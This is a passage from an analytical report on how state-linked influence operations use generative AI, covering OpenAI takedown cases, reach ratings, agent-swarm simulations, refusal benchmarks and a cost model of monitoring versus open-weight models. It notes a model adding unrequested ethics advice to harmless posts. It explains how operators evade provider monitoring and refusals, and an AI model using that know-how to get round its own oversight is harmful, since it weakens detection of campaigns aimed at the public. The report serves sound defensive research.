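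Operators also need numbers to show their funders. Recorded Future found that CopyCop tracked visits to its sites, and noted that Russian operators increasingly used such measurements to convince officials in Moscow that their work was effective. The Gnida Project's *Recent Social Design Agency leak points to Storm-1516 coordination* describes reports shared by an official in Russia's Presidential Administration. The reports credited 17 to 19 "counterparties" with spreading false stories and generating millions of views, and emphasized the reach of articles debunking those stories. Fact-checks could therefore help operators justify their budgets.

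## Have operators become more skilled, and do they reach more people?

Publishing thousands of articles a day doesn't necessarily make an operator better at getting people to read them. That takes skill in writing convincingly in the audience's language, choosing a message the audience will care about, hiding who is speaking, and getting the articles in front of real people. Generative AI has clearly improved operators' language. It has done less for their targeting and concealment, and the published cases contain little evidence that it helps them gain an audience.

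### Language

Operators' remaining mistakes are good evidence that AI has improved their writing, because several occur in text that a chatbot didn't write or that somebody altered afterwards. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how the people promoting the International Burke Institute told ChatGPT to hide any sign that they were Russian. But ChatGPT didn't write the articles on the institute's website, one of which mentioned Germany's "Svetofor coalition". Germans called it the traffic-light coalition, after its parties' colours, and *svetofor* means "traffic light" in Russian and several related languages. Somebody had probably machine-translated a Slavic text.

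One of the operation's Telegram channels, which posed as an American news outlet, promised "a totally unhackneyed perspective on hazzy". A user used ChatGPT to make the channel's profile picture and summarise its posts in Russian, but apparently did not use it to check the channel's English.

The operators of Stop News, a Russian campaign aimed at Africa and Britain, made a smaller mistake. According to OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025), a caption in one of their French videos used *ces* ("these") instead of *ses* ("its"), although ChatGPT had translated the script correctly. The two words sound the same, so the operators probably transcribed the caption from the soundtrack and had nobody who knew French to check it.

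Attempts to disguise AI writing caused errors too, because operators who can now get fluent text can't always proofread it. Many readers treat frequent em dashes as a sign of a chatbot, so the user behind No Bell, a probably Russian operation in Africa, sometimes told ChatGPT to leave them out. OpenAI found one of this user's articles on a Ghanaian news site with the dashes deleted and nothing in their place. The deletions garbled the text, which anyone with good English would have fixed by adding commas.

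The improvement matters most for long articles. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that AI helped the Iranian operators of Bogus Bylines write authentically enough for legitimate outlets to publish their work, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Before AI, the GRU's invented journalists gave themselves away by plagiarising one another.

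Operators can write grammatically and still misjudge what people find funny or natural. CyberScoop's *"Likely" Chinese influence operation tried to use ChatGPT to stir debate on data centers* describes some of the images from Chinese operators as clunky and too direct, made by people unfamiliar with both English and what spreads online. The Chinese police unit that attacked the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi had a similar problem with a hashtag it launched in October 2025, which meant "right-wing symbiont". By November, accounts posting the same pictures had switched to a more idiomatic Japanese version, which suggests somebody had noticed that the first one sounded wrong.

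These cases may make operators look clumsier than they are. A campaign without visible mistakes is harder to find, and investigators like to publish the mistakes they find because these mistakes help show where an operator comes from.

### Targeting

Operators already had plenty of themes and slogans before chatbots could suggest more. The plan against Takaichi that ChatGPT refused to work on had six parts, including complaints from fake foreign residents, accusations of far-right sympathies and anger about American tariffs. The unit's later status report described a similar campaign, so the unit evidently didn't need ChatGPT's advice. OpenAI found that none of the campaign's YouTube videos had more than four views by late November. The campaign's most popular picture on Pixiv, a Japanese art site, had 108 views. Account removals may be the reason, rather than poor targeting, since the user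 reported that platforms had removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days.

Choosing a subject that people already argue about takes little skill. The Data Center Bandwagon accounts blamed data centres for high electricity bills, as many Americans were already doing. Ben Nimmo, who devised the Breakout Scale and is now OpenAI's principal investigator, told CyberScoop that he saw no signs the operation had influenced the debate. Operators who join a popular cause can look more effective than they are, because observers may credit them with posts that real people would have shared anyway.

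Dark Clark, the Russian operation in Latin America, chose its subject more cleverly. Its operators claimed that in May 2026 they had used a fake email address to impersonate an education authority in Lima, Peru. Their email told schools to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned Stepan Bandera, a wartime Ukrainian nationalist whose followers massacred Polish civilians. Bot Mutiny reports that matching stories appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press. Whoever thought of this understood that an obscure message to schools in Peru could cause a quarrel between Poles and Ukrainians.

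A model could suggest an idea like that, and operators may increasingly ask models to do so. But coming up with such an idea is a different skill from tailoring a message to each reader, which added little in the persuasion experiments. Dark Clark needed one good fake that journalists in two countries would want to write about.

### Concealment

AI removes some of the clues that used to expose operators, such as bad grammar and repeated wording. But using a commercial chatbot creates new clues, because the provider can see the operator's requests. An OpenAI investigation that began with AI-written social media posts exposed the whole Burke Institute operation, including parts that didn't involve ChatGPT.

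Many of the other clues had little to do with writing. One of the invented journalists in Bogus Bylines, "Ervin B. Hoskins", called himself an American freelance writer, but according to The Straits Times, X showed that his account used an app from West Asia, and Instagram showed that he was based in Iran. No Bell's author, "Dr Manuel Godsin", supposedly had a doctorate from the University of Bergen, but OpenAI found no trace of him in the university's library or Norway's national research database. His photograph also appeared on a Russian legal networking site as the picture of a law student in St Petersburg, a mistake that an AI-generated face would have avoided.

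The Burke Institute was careless in ways that a quick search could reveal. It copied an article from the Migration Policy Institute and credited it to Kate Howell, an Australian professor of food chemistry. One of the real authors was Kate Hooper, so somebody may have confused the two. The institute also claimed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts. Brandt reports in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* that it listed at least three current or former experts from the Council on Foreign Relations, where she works, and that none of them had heard of the institute.

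Dark Clark used real people as cover. Its research centre described itself as studying the Indian diaspora in Latin America, and its local employees did genuine research. Russian operators seem to have directed it through a fake persona called "Mia Clark". An employee who doesn't know about the deception can't reveal it, and won't behave suspiciously when meeting a journalist or an official.

### What "Fish Food" shows about reach

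In May 2024 Nimmo said that AI didn't solve operators' main problem, distribution, according to a report on Michigan Public's website. The batch of seven tweets from Fish Food, OpenAI's name for the ChatGPT accounts linked to Rybar, is close to a test of this. The same model wrote all seven at the same time and from the same instructions, so they probably didn't differ much in quality. Of the six that OpenAI found on X, the most and least viewed compare as follows:

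| | Most viewed tweet | Least viewed tweet |
|---|---|---|
| Views | Over 150,000 | 57 |
| The account's followers | Over 600,000 | 827 |
| Views per follower | About 0.25 | About 0.07 |

The more popular account had about 725 times as many followers, but its tweet got over 2,600 times as many views, far more than the difference in followers alone would explain. X may have recommended the tweet to people who didn't follow the account, or the smaller account may have had more inactive followers. Either way, the operator's choice of account mattered far more than having AI write the text.

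This wasn't a controlled experiment. The tweets had different wording, and the operator could have given the best one to the largest account. A proper test would assign the tweets to accounts at random and repeat this many times. Views can also come from bots, although nobody has shown that these did.

Stop News had a YouTube channel and a TikTok channel, each with about 1,900 followers, on which an AI-generated newsreader praised Russia. Although the channels were about the same size, OpenAI found that views per video ranged from 87 to 63,300, also a more than 700-fold difference. Views therefore don't depend only on followers. TikTok in particular shows people videos from accounts they don't follow, and an operator who can make dozens of cheap videos has more chances for one to reach a large audience.

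A video that draws many views by luck may still achieve little. The YouTube channel averaged 5,100 views per video, but OpenAI saw no evidence that anyone had shared the videos or that the media had cited them. The operation's main X account had 172 followers, and none of its posts got more than four retweets.

Views alone aren't worth much. When researchers for the NATO centre in Riga bought advertisements, they got about 1,600 views per euro. At that price, the 150,000 views of Rybar's most popular tweet would cost about €95. This comparison understates the value of a large following. Followers probably trust an account they chose more than an advertisement, and the account can reach them again every day at no extra cost.

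Rybar's network also used AI to make its accounts seem to agree with one another. Four Telegram channels posted comments from the same batch, and two of them quoted the others as if they had found the posts independently. This can make an opinion look more common, but mostly to people who already read those channels.

In its sales pitch, Rybar mainly offered distribution, including running X and Telegram accounts, paying French-language media to publish articles and providing a network of accounts to amplify them. Another proposal offered local agents and large public events. ChatGPT helped translate and edit these documents, but it couldn't supply the services they described, and OpenAI found no sign that the events or agents ever existed.

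### Comparing the ratings

OpenAI uses the Breakout Scale to rate the operations it exposes. None of its first five cases, in May 2024, rated above Category Two, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops*. Its later ratings cover almost the whole scale:

| Operation | Rating | How far it got |
|---|---|---|
| Tech and Tariffs (June 2026) | 1 | Posts on X, most with little or no engagement |
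| Data Center Bandwagon (June 2026) | 2 | Little attention outside its own accounts |
| Stop News (October 2025) | 2, previously 3 | Websites and social media with little real audience |
| International Burke Institute (August 2026) | Low 3 | Several platforms, including Telegram channels with 10,000 to 20,000 followers |
| Fish Food (February 2026) | High 3 | Popular X and Telegram accounts |
| Trolling Stone (February 2026) | Low 4 | Articles in regional Argentine outlets |
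| No Bell (February 2026) | Low 4 | Articles on African news sites |
| Bogus Bylines (October 2026) | 4 for articles, 2 for comments | Almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets |
| Dark Clark (October 2026) | 5 | Stories in the Peruvian and Polish press |

OpenAI's *"Tech and Tariffs" Campaign* (2026) gives that operation's rating, and CyberScoop reports that the two Chinese operations from June were rated 1 and 2. Bot Mutiny gives the October 2026 ratings and reports that Dark Clark was the first Category Five operation OpenAI had disrupted.

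The operations at the top of the table got other people to publish or discuss their material. No Bell's user wrote Facebook posts and long articles with ChatGPT. One Facebook page had about 3,000 followers, and three new ones had almost none, but the articles appeared on a range of news websites. A search for Godsin's byline found 53 articles, and South Africa's *Sunday Independent* published at least one. Another article proposed Angola's president for the Nobel Peace Prize, and the user told ChatGPT that this was meant to antagonise Donald Trump's team.

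Bogus Bylines offers the same comparison within one operation. Its operators used ChatGPT to refine articles and write pitches to editors, and also to produce batches of comments in English and Persian. The comments got little response, but some outlets that accepted the articles had large audiences, including one with nearly 2 million Facebook followers, Antoniuk reports. OpenAI thought the activity looked like the work of a hired firm, but couldn't identify one.

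Dark Clark's use of AI was the furthest removed from its audience. The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports for an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI didn't see them using it to create content for the campaign. The exceptions included fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, some of which spread widely enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials. Some stories about the Bandera email included a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament, which fits Category Five because that category covers amplification by prominent people. If schools had held the events, the operation might have reached Category Six.

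Dark Clark's operators probably also had long experience. OpenAI found signs of a connection to the Company, the former Prigozhin network, which often spent over $300,000 a month on placing articles and so already knew how to get stories into newspapers. Antoniuk quotes OpenAI as saying that Dark Clark and Bogus Bylines closely resembled complex operations from before AI, except that AI made some of the work easier.

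A front organisation doesn't guarantee success. The Burke Institute had an elaborate website, a "sovereignty index" that favoured Russia and perhaps a few real representatives in Israel. According to Brandt, Meta found that the institute's operators had also tried to put fabricated papers by fictitious authors on real academic websites. The operation still didn't get beyond the low end of Category Three. Brandt concludes that AI is accelerating foreign influence operations but not completely changing them. The institute's infrastructure could still become useful, especially if journalists start citing its index.

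### How much the ratings prove

Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI has observed that, among the 30 influence operations it has exposed, those that get content into real media tend to reach further than those that rely on fake accounts. This is plausible, but it partly results from how the scale works. An article in a mainstream outlet puts an operation in Category Four even if hardly anyone reads it. Fish Food stayed in Category Three because OpenAI saw no mainstream outlet amplify its content, even though Rybar's main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers.

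Getting published doesn't always take skill, either. One of the Iranian personas posted in the community section of Daily Kos, an American political website. Daily Kos told NPR that this section is separate from its staff reports, and according to a disclaimer, staff don't review the posts in advance. A post there is closer to a social media post than to an article an editor has chosen.

OpenAI originally put Stop News in Category Three because it seemed to have "information partnerships" with several British websites. The French agency VIGINUM and other researchers later found that the partnerships were probably fictional. The operators had used technical flaws in the websites to add content without the administrators' knowledge. OpenAI then lowered the rating to Category Two. Researchers could misjudge other planted articles in the same way, because they can't tell from a byline on a news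 site whether an editor liked the article, somebody paid for it or nobody checked it.

The operators' own accounts are weak evidence of their impact. Dark Clark's staff took credit in their reports for events they had nothing to do with, so OpenAI warned against taking such claims at face value. People who exaggerate to their superiors may also find it harder to learn which of their methods work.

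The increase from Category Two in 2024 to Category Five in 2026 doesn't show that operations in general are reaching more people, because OpenAI chooses which cases to publish and rates them itself. Its investigators may have become better at finding complex operations, or more interested in them. The Internet Research Agency's protests in Houston in 2016 already fitted Category Six, so Dark Clark isn't a new high for influence operations.

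### Could AI agents supply the missing skill?

So far, operators have mostly used AI as a writing tool. AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision, could also run accounts, choose whom to talk to and learn from the results. In 2026 an article in *Science* warned about "malicious AI swarms", or groups of these agents. *IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) explains the reasoning behind this concern. Older bots repeated themselves and were bad at conversation. People were more convincing, but they were slow and expensive, and a small staff couldn't easily pass as many different people for long.

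A swarm of AI agents could build relationships with users cheaply. Each agent would have its own account, memory and style, and would join conversations at different times while working towards a shared goal. Investigators who looked at one account would see what looked like an ordinary person, and readers might think that many people had independently reached the same view. If agents can build relationships this way, they could both hide an operation and give it an audience.

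Olejnik and colleagues built a simulated social network to study such campaigns. Some agents play civilians, each with a personality, a list of accounts to follow and numerical scores for beliefs, such as trust in a particular source. Others play operators, who post and reply in public. A manager, invisible to the civilians, watches the campaign and gives the operators private instructions.

When an operator publishes a post, the network's rules determine which civilians can see it. If a civilian encounters the post, another model assesses it, and a fixed rule determines whether the civilian's score changes and by how much. The researchers then run a matching simulation without the operators and compare the two:

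lift = movement towards the campaign's goal with operators − movement without them

For example, if civilians' average trust in a source rises by five points with the operators present and two points without them, the lift is three points. The researchers tested the system with up to 100,000 agents.

This lets researchers trace a change in belief back to particular posts, which is rarely possible on a real platform. But they have to choose how the network distributes posts and how strongly a post can affect a civilian, and those are the main things in dispute. A simulation can compare campaign designs under the same assumptions, but it can't show that a swarm would win over real people. Olejnik and colleagues say their measure doesn't estimate real-world persuasion.

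Parts of a swarm already exist. An influence-for-hire operator used Claude to choose its personas' reactions, and the NATO centre has an automated posting system. But nothing the personas posted went viral, and the NATO researchers tested their system only briefly, with harmless posts. None of the operations in the ratings table depended on anything like a swarm, and the highest-rated ones relied on editors and real employees.

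This evidence can't rule out swarms. A successful swarm would look like ordinary people talking, and an operator could run it on open-weight models without any AI company seeing it. The operator might also aim to gain trust in a few small communities, in which case success wouldn't appear in view counts or in a high Breakout Scale rating. The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit suggests that AI-written personas can persuade people in a welcoming forum for months without anyone noticing.

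Agents may be most useful for the methods that already work. Bogus Bylines approached editors by email, and Dark Clark's employees apparently took direction from someone who didn't exist. An agent could write to hundreds of editors, follow up with those who reply and revise each article to suit the outlet. It could also play a remote manager who assigns research and comments on drafts. Neither job needs a large following, because the outlet or the employees provide the credibility.

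This would probably work best for the first operators to try it. Editors who receive hundreds of fluent pitches from strangers will become more suspicious, much as phishing victims became more careful after losing money. Editors could ask new writers for references or a phone call, or stop accepting unsolicited articles, which would also shut out many genuine freelancers.

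## Can AI companies make misuse expensive?

An AI company can train its model to refuse propaganda requests, which lowers the share of its outputs that an operator can use, or it can watch for misuse and ban the accounts responsible. The second half of Musser's cost analysis estimates how much bans add to an operator's costs. The added cost depends mostly on what else the operator could use.

### What a ban costs

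A banned operator can usually open another account. Musser assumes this takes a worker between half an hour and two hours. At the wages in his study, that time costs an average of $6.84, which he calls the penalty, P. He admits this estimate may be too high, since a new email address is sometimes enough.

The detection rate, λ, is the chance that the company notices the misuse and bans the account, for each output generated. Drafts that the operator throws away count too. An operator who wants n usable posts has to generate n/p drafts, and should therefore expect λn/p bans. Bans arrive at random, and after each one the operator starts again with a clean record. On average, the total cost is:

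cost of n posts = (n/p) × (w/(αL) + IC + Pλ)

In the worked example used earlier, reviewing and generating a draft costs 11 cents. Suppose that nine in ten drafts are usable and that each ban costs $5, or an hour's wages. Writing 10,000 posts by hand would cost $5,000. With a monitored model, the cost depends on the detection rate:

| Detection rate per draft | Expected bans | Cost of the bans | Total cost of 10,000 posts |
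|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1 | $6 | $1,228 |
| 0.1% | 11 | $56 | $1,278 |
| 1% | 111 | $556 | $1,778 |
| 6.8% | 756 | $3,778 | $5,000 |

Musser found a similar pattern across his simulations. Below about 0.1%, monitoring hardly affects the operator. Between 0.1% and 1%, the costs become noticeable. Between 1% and 10%, bans cancel out everything the operator saves by using the model instead of hiring writers. For a model whose outputs are usable 75% of the time, he estimated that this happens at 4% on average, with a 95% interval from 0.9% to 12%.

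AI companies don't publish their detection rates, but one case allows a rough estimate. LKM Company, the French advertising agency, published at least 8,913 articles on its fake news sites. If Claude wrote all of them and the agency lost its access only once, at the end, the detection rate was about one in 9,000, or 0.01%. Both assumptions are guesses, and a request for a news article looks more innocent than a request for fifty angry comments. Still, the real rate would have to be many times higher for bans to cost operators much.

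The equation may understate what a ban costs an operator. AI companies often ban whole clusters of accounts, and they recognise some returning operators by their habits, so an operator who comes back doesn't always start with a clean record.

### When the operator can download a model instead

So far, the only alternative to the monitored model has been human writers. An operator can also download an open-weight model, which nobody can monitor or ban. Let p₁ be the usable share of the monitored model and p₂ that of the open one. If both cost the same to run, a usable post costs (w/(αL) + IC + Pλ)/p₁ from the monitored model and (w/(αL) + IC)/p₂ from the open one. The operator therefore stays with the monitored model only while

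Pλ < (w/(αL) + IC)(p₁ − p₂)/p₂

The left side is the average cost of bans per draft, and the right side is how much the better model saves the operator per draft by giving the reviewer fewer bad ones to read. If the open model is just as good, the right side is zero and any monitoring at all drives the operator away.

Suppose p₁ is 0.90 and the open model is nine-tenths as good, so p₂ is 0.81. The right side is $0.11 × 0.09/0.81, or about 1.2 cents. With a $5 penalty, the operator switches to the open model once λ passes 0.24%, or about one ban in every 410 drafts. At that threshold, a usable post costs 13.6 cents from either model, compared with 12.2 cents from the monitored model without bans. Over ten million posts, monitoring can add at most about $136,000 to the operator's costs. Without an open alternative, it could have added almost $3.8 million before the operator went back to human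 writers.

This maximum doesn't depend on the penalty. It equals

n(w/(αL) + IC)(1/p₂ − 1/p₁)

and P has dropped out. A company that makes its bans ten times as costly drives the operator away at a tenth of the detection rate, but the operator's bill stops rising at the same place. Only the difference between the two models changes it:

| Usable share of the open model | Detection rate at which the operator leaves | Most that monitoring can add over ten million posts |
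|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 1.1% | $611,000 |
| 0.81 | 0.24% | $136,000 |
| 0.85 | 0.13% | $72,000 |
| 0.88 | 0.05% | $28,000 |
| 0.90 | 0% | $0 |

Musser's estimates of the maximum vary. He puts it at under $250,000 when the open model is 90% as good and both models produce usable output more than half the time. But his sensitivity analysis gives $740,000 when 75% and 70% of their outputs are usable, even though that gap is narrower. The higher figure is hard to reconcile with his equation, which gives about $96,000 at his average values.

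Setting up an open model also costs money, which matters most to small operators. If the operator in the example has to spend $600 on fine-tuning first, monitoring can add up to $736 to the cost of a 10,000-post campaign, or about seven cents a post. Over ten million posts, the $600 is negligible. Musser compared two equally good models, one of them monitored with a detection rate of 0.1%, and found that fine-tuning the other saved money only above about 130,000 posts. Monitoring therefore adds more to the cost per post for a lone operator or a small firm than for a government. A very small campaign may avoid this cost altogether, because at a detection rate of 0.1%, an operator who needs only a hundred posts has about a 90% chance of finishing without a ban.

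### How far behind are open-weight models?

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one index of capability. It found that the best open-weight models released since January 2026 had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, up from its estimate of three months the previous October. On 3 December 2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the leading closed models and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

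The gap is wider for some skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 finding that open models were six to seven months behind in hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute had estimated four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). These figures suggest that the gap was a matter of months throughout 2026, but they don't suggest that it was steadily closing.

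Four months of general progress probably makes little difference to a short political comment, because model size mattered little in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2024 experiment. The share of usable drafts also can't exceed 100%, so two models can both come close to that limit on an easy task even if they differ widely on a hard one. If 99% of the monitored model's drafts were usable and 97% of the open model's, monitoring could add at most about $23,000 to the cost of ten million posts.

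Monitoring may stay more effective against misuse that involves harder tasks. An agent that writes to editors, answers their questions and revises an article has to get many steps right, so an open model that fails twice as often would be a poor substitute for a company's model. But an operator who can wait a few months can usually download an open model as good as the one they were denied.

The best open models need expensive servers, so an operator with a single desktop computer has to use a weaker one. That operator may have to wait longer for the performance of the leading models, but Epoch AI reported in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched it within a year.

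### How often do current models refuse?

Refusals can push an operator towards an open model even without bans, because they lower p₁. *InfoOps Bench* measures refusals using recent material. Quelle and colleagues collect about a million items a week from outlets and accounts linked to Russia, China and Iran. Software extracts the claims, scores how harmful each would be if many people believed it, and drops those that fact-checks confirm. Each week the researchers test every model on 50 claims, using four kinds of prompt, from a bare request for a social media post to prompts that cast the model as an influencer or campaigner. Another model judges the answers, and it agreed with human judges 92% of the time on whether a model had complied.

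The researchers also asked for posts about harmless facts, such as France hosting the 2024 Olympics. The results show how often some of the models complied with each kind of request in July 2026:

| Model | Harmful state-linked claims | Harmless political facts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 13% | 70% |
| Kimi K3 | 25% | 88% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44% | 95% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 91% |
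| GLM 5.2 | 76% | 99% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 78% | 97% |
| Ministral 14B | 91% | 96% |

A company's choices seem to matter more than the size of its models. All three Mistral models complied with at least 88% of the harmful requests, and in more than 60% of their answers they made the claim worse by inventing details. GPT-5.6 Sol never did this, and it toned the claim down in 35% of its answers. Newer models aren't always safer. Claude Opus 5 complied with 13% of requests, whereas its predecessor complied with about 3%.

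An operator might get more out of the cautious models than these rates imply. Opus 5 wrote some kind of post in 56% of cases, and although many of these posts softened or questioned the claim, a reviewer could edit that out. All the prompts were in English, and Quelle and colleagues expect models to comply more often in other languages. NATO StratCom COE, a research centre in Riga, tried to misuse eight models and found a similarly wide range of vulnerability scores, from 5.75% to 80% (*Beyond Spam Bots*).

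Refusals and bans reinforce each other. Suppose the monitored model in the worked example refuses half of all requests, and software discards the refusals so nobody has to read them. Each usable post then costs 13.3 cents, still slightly less than the open model's 13.6 cents. But the operator makes twice as many requests per post, and each request risks detection. A detection rate of 0.02% would then make the operator switch to the open model.

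Some refusals also disappear when an operator downloads a model. Moonshot, the Chinese company behind Kimi K3, blocked 55 of 200 requests critical of China before they reached the model. A filter like this runs on the company's servers and isn't in the model's weights. Quelle and colleagues couldn't generally tell which refusals came from such filters and which came from training. People can also remove trained refusals from an open model.

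Small models that run on ordinary computers may not need any such changes. In *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, Olejnik (2025) had four of these models reply to 180 Reddit discussions as eight invented people, from far left to far right. None of the 11,520 replies was a refusal. The models stayed in character, and the choice of persona mattered more than the choice of model. In a later blog post, Olejnik reported that the simulated campaigns in *IO Factory* had also worked with several open-weight models.

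These results aren't comparable with those from *InfoOps Bench*, because arguing for a political position is a more ordinary request than spreading a harmful claim from a hostile state. The quality of the replies is also uncertain. One of the four models scored all the replies, including its own, and most replies missed the requested length. Olejnik didn't test whether they persuaded anyone. The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that an operator who wants short partisan comments no longer needs an AI company's permission. Olejnik argues that defenders should therefore put less effort into restricting models and more into detecting campaigns, for instance by looking for accounts whose tone and opinions are unnaturally consistent.

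### The campaign against Sanae Takaichi

The Chinese police operation against Takaichi is the clearest published example of a refusal and what followed it. In mid-October 2025, after she criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit her. OpenAI says the model refused and the user didn't continue the conversation. At the end of the month the user came back and asked it to polish a status report on the campaign, which was already running. The campaign used five of the six themes in the original plan, leaving out only praise for conditions in Inner Mongolia. The posts that OpenAI found didn't appear to come from its models.

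The refusal therefore delayed the campaign by about two weeks at most. The campaign reached very few people, but nothing suggests that the refusal was the reason. ChatGPT might have supplied a more natural Japanese hashtag than the one the unit first used, so the refusal may have made the campaign somewhat worse.

Musser's inequality explains why the refusal achieved so little. The police units reported running Chinese open-weight models on their own machines, so they had probably already paid to set one up. The inequality doesn't explain why the user returned to ChatGPT. It assumes that users weigh the risks carefully, and a careful user wouldn't have shown an American company a report on a covert operation that its model had just refused to plan.

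Convenience is the most likely explanation. Musser also thought that a refusal or a quick ban might deter some propagandists from using AI at all, but the published cases give little support for this. Stop News returned to ChatGPT after a ban, and OpenAI found it writing prompts that seemed meant for other companies' video generators. An operator can therefore move one task to another tool and keep using the first for the rest.

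### What a monitored account gives away

OpenAI learned about the campaign against Takaichi because the user kept using ChatGPT. The user also described more than 100 tactics, some of which platforms could not easily have discovered. In one, officers forged documents from a US county court and sent them to a social media company, hoping it would take down a critic's account. An official noted that the attempt had not been carried through but showed potential. A platform that knows about this tactic can check such documents with the court.

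Other details gave investigators leads. The user described setting up fake Bluesky accounts in the names of leading dissidents before the dissidents could establish themselves there. OpenAI then found five accounts imitating the same man, all created on one day in December 2024. It also found an X account that had posted the campaign's hashtag about Takaichi and, ten months earlier, insults aimed at a Chinese dissident and a human rights group. These posts linked campaigns that might otherwise have looked unrelated.

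None of this value appears in the cost equation, which counts only the time an operator needs to open a new account after a ban. If the ban also leads a platform to remove a network that took months to build, the operator could lose thousands of dollars. An operator who knew this would move to an open model immediately, and the maximum in the equation would still hold. Operators who don't know it, or don't think about it, stay and lose far more, so monitoring works best against people who misjudge the risk.

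Plenty of operators still seem willing to use ChatGPT despite the risk of exposure. The Chinese users behind Tech and Tariffs connected through VPNs to hide their location, then had ChatGPT edit their work reports. Dark Clark's operators were still using it to write to their superiors in 2026, more than two years after OpenAI began publishing takedown reports.

Companies also get leads from one another, as OpenAI did from Meta in the Uncle Spam and No Bell cases. An operator who uses one company's model for text, another's for video and a third company's platform for distribution gives all three a chance to notice something suspicious.

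Companies that detect misuse have to decide how long to watch an account before banning it. An immediate ban stops the company from helping the operator, but it also stops the company from learning more and may send the operator to a model whose use nobody can monitor. Waiting means continuing to serve people who may be harassing dissidents. The user in the Takaichi case still had access two weeks after the refusal and used ChatGPT in that time to polish the unit's paperwork. What OpenAI learned was probably worth more than the editing help, but that would be harder to argue if the model had been writing the posts.

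### Identity checks and ordinary users

Companies could make bans more costly for operators by checking who their customers are. OpenAI once did a little of this by requiring early users of GPT-3 to describe what they wanted it for before they got access, but it dropped the waiting list after about eighteen months, and the one for its image generator DALL·E 2 after five months. Musser mentions requiring users to prove they are human as a stricter option, and notes that a subscription fee has a similar effect because a banned operator has to pay it again.

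Adding a $20 fee to the $5 penalty in the worked example would make the operator switch to the open model at a detection rate of 0.05% instead of 0.24%. The fee wouldn't raise the $136,000 maximum, because the open model would still be free. Checks like these are most effective against people who won't or can't run their own model. The best evidence is that Indian fact-checkers noticed a drop in the use of ElevenLabs after it introduced a small fee.

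Determined operators can get around identity checks. The Internet Research Agency opened PayPal accounts with real Americans' Social Security numbers, and vendors sell phone verifications for cents. An operator can also reach a model through another company's app, and then the AI company may know only the app's developer. The AI company can threaten to cut the developer off, but it then relies on the developer to check users.

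Ordinary users have to pass the same identity checks. Suppose 100 million people each spend two minutes on a check. That takes 3.3 million hours, worth almost $17 million even at the $5 an hour in the worked example. Operators' costs would match that only if more than 120 of them each made ten million posts and paid the $136,000 maximum. These illustrative figures leave out the checks' other benefits, such as deterring fraud. They also leave out the loss of privacy, which matters most to people like the dissidents the Chinese police units were trying to silence.

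Stricter monitoring also harms honest users. If a detector wrongly flags one innocent request in 100,000, a user who makes 10,000 requests a year has almost a 10% chance of being wrongly banned that year. Refusals affect honest users more often than bans do. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell short on three in ten of the harmless posts in *InfoOps Bench*, partly because it added unrequested advice about journalistic ethics. Models that wrote more of the harmless posts generally wrote more of the harmful ones too.

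A company could spare most people these problems by asking for identification only when someone appears to be running an operation, for example by opening dozens of accounts or requesting hundreds of political comments a day. This would have inconvenienced the Bangladeshi user with 29 Claude accounts, but it would do little about Dark Clark, whose operators mainly needed help with a few documents and their reports to their boss.

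## Can defenders raise the price of accounts, reach and hired services?

AI companies can raise the cost of generating text only slightly, because operators can download a model instead. Defenders may have a better chance of making phone numbers, access to a newspaper's readers and contractors with political connections expensive, because these have no downloadable substitute. The best evidence on how to do this comes from attempts to disrupt cybercrime services.

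### What worked against crime services

In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues looked for the part of the spam business that sellers would find hardest to replace. They collected nearly a billion web addresses from three months of spam and picked out the shops that sold medicines, replica luxury goods or pirated software. They identified the companies that hosted these shops' websites and placed over 100 orders to find out which banks received the payments.

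Domain names cost less than a dollar in bulk, and thousands of companies offered hosting. Far fewer banks were willing to handle the payments. Three banks handled them for over 95% of the goods advertised, and opening an account at a new bank took days or weeks.

McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012), in *Priceless*, studied what happened when brand owners went after these accounts. A brand owner bought something from a shop, traced the payment to a bank and complained to Visa or Mastercard, which could fine the bank. The researchers followed 40 sales networks for two years by placing orders of their own. Whenever one of a network's payment accounts stopped working, they recorded what happened to their next order:

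| Next order from the same network | No complaint (185 accounts) | Complaint (48 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Went through a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| Failed | 18% | 21% |

Complaints seldom shut a network down, but they usually forced it to change banks. Banks commonly held back 10% of a risky seller's revenue for three to six months to cover refunds. A network that lost its account was likely to lose this money too, often more than $1 million.

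Complaints hurt software sellers most. Six of their 16 accounts had no working replacement, compared with four of 32 for medicine sellers. The numbers are small and brand owners chose their own targets, but McCoy and colleagues plausibly argue that software sellers fared worse because brand owners pursued every network and complained about each new account, until even banks that specialised in risky customers had no reason to accept these sellers. Medicine sellers tried to keep investigators out by demanding photo ID from new customers. One of their advertisers said that only about 10% of orders were still going through.

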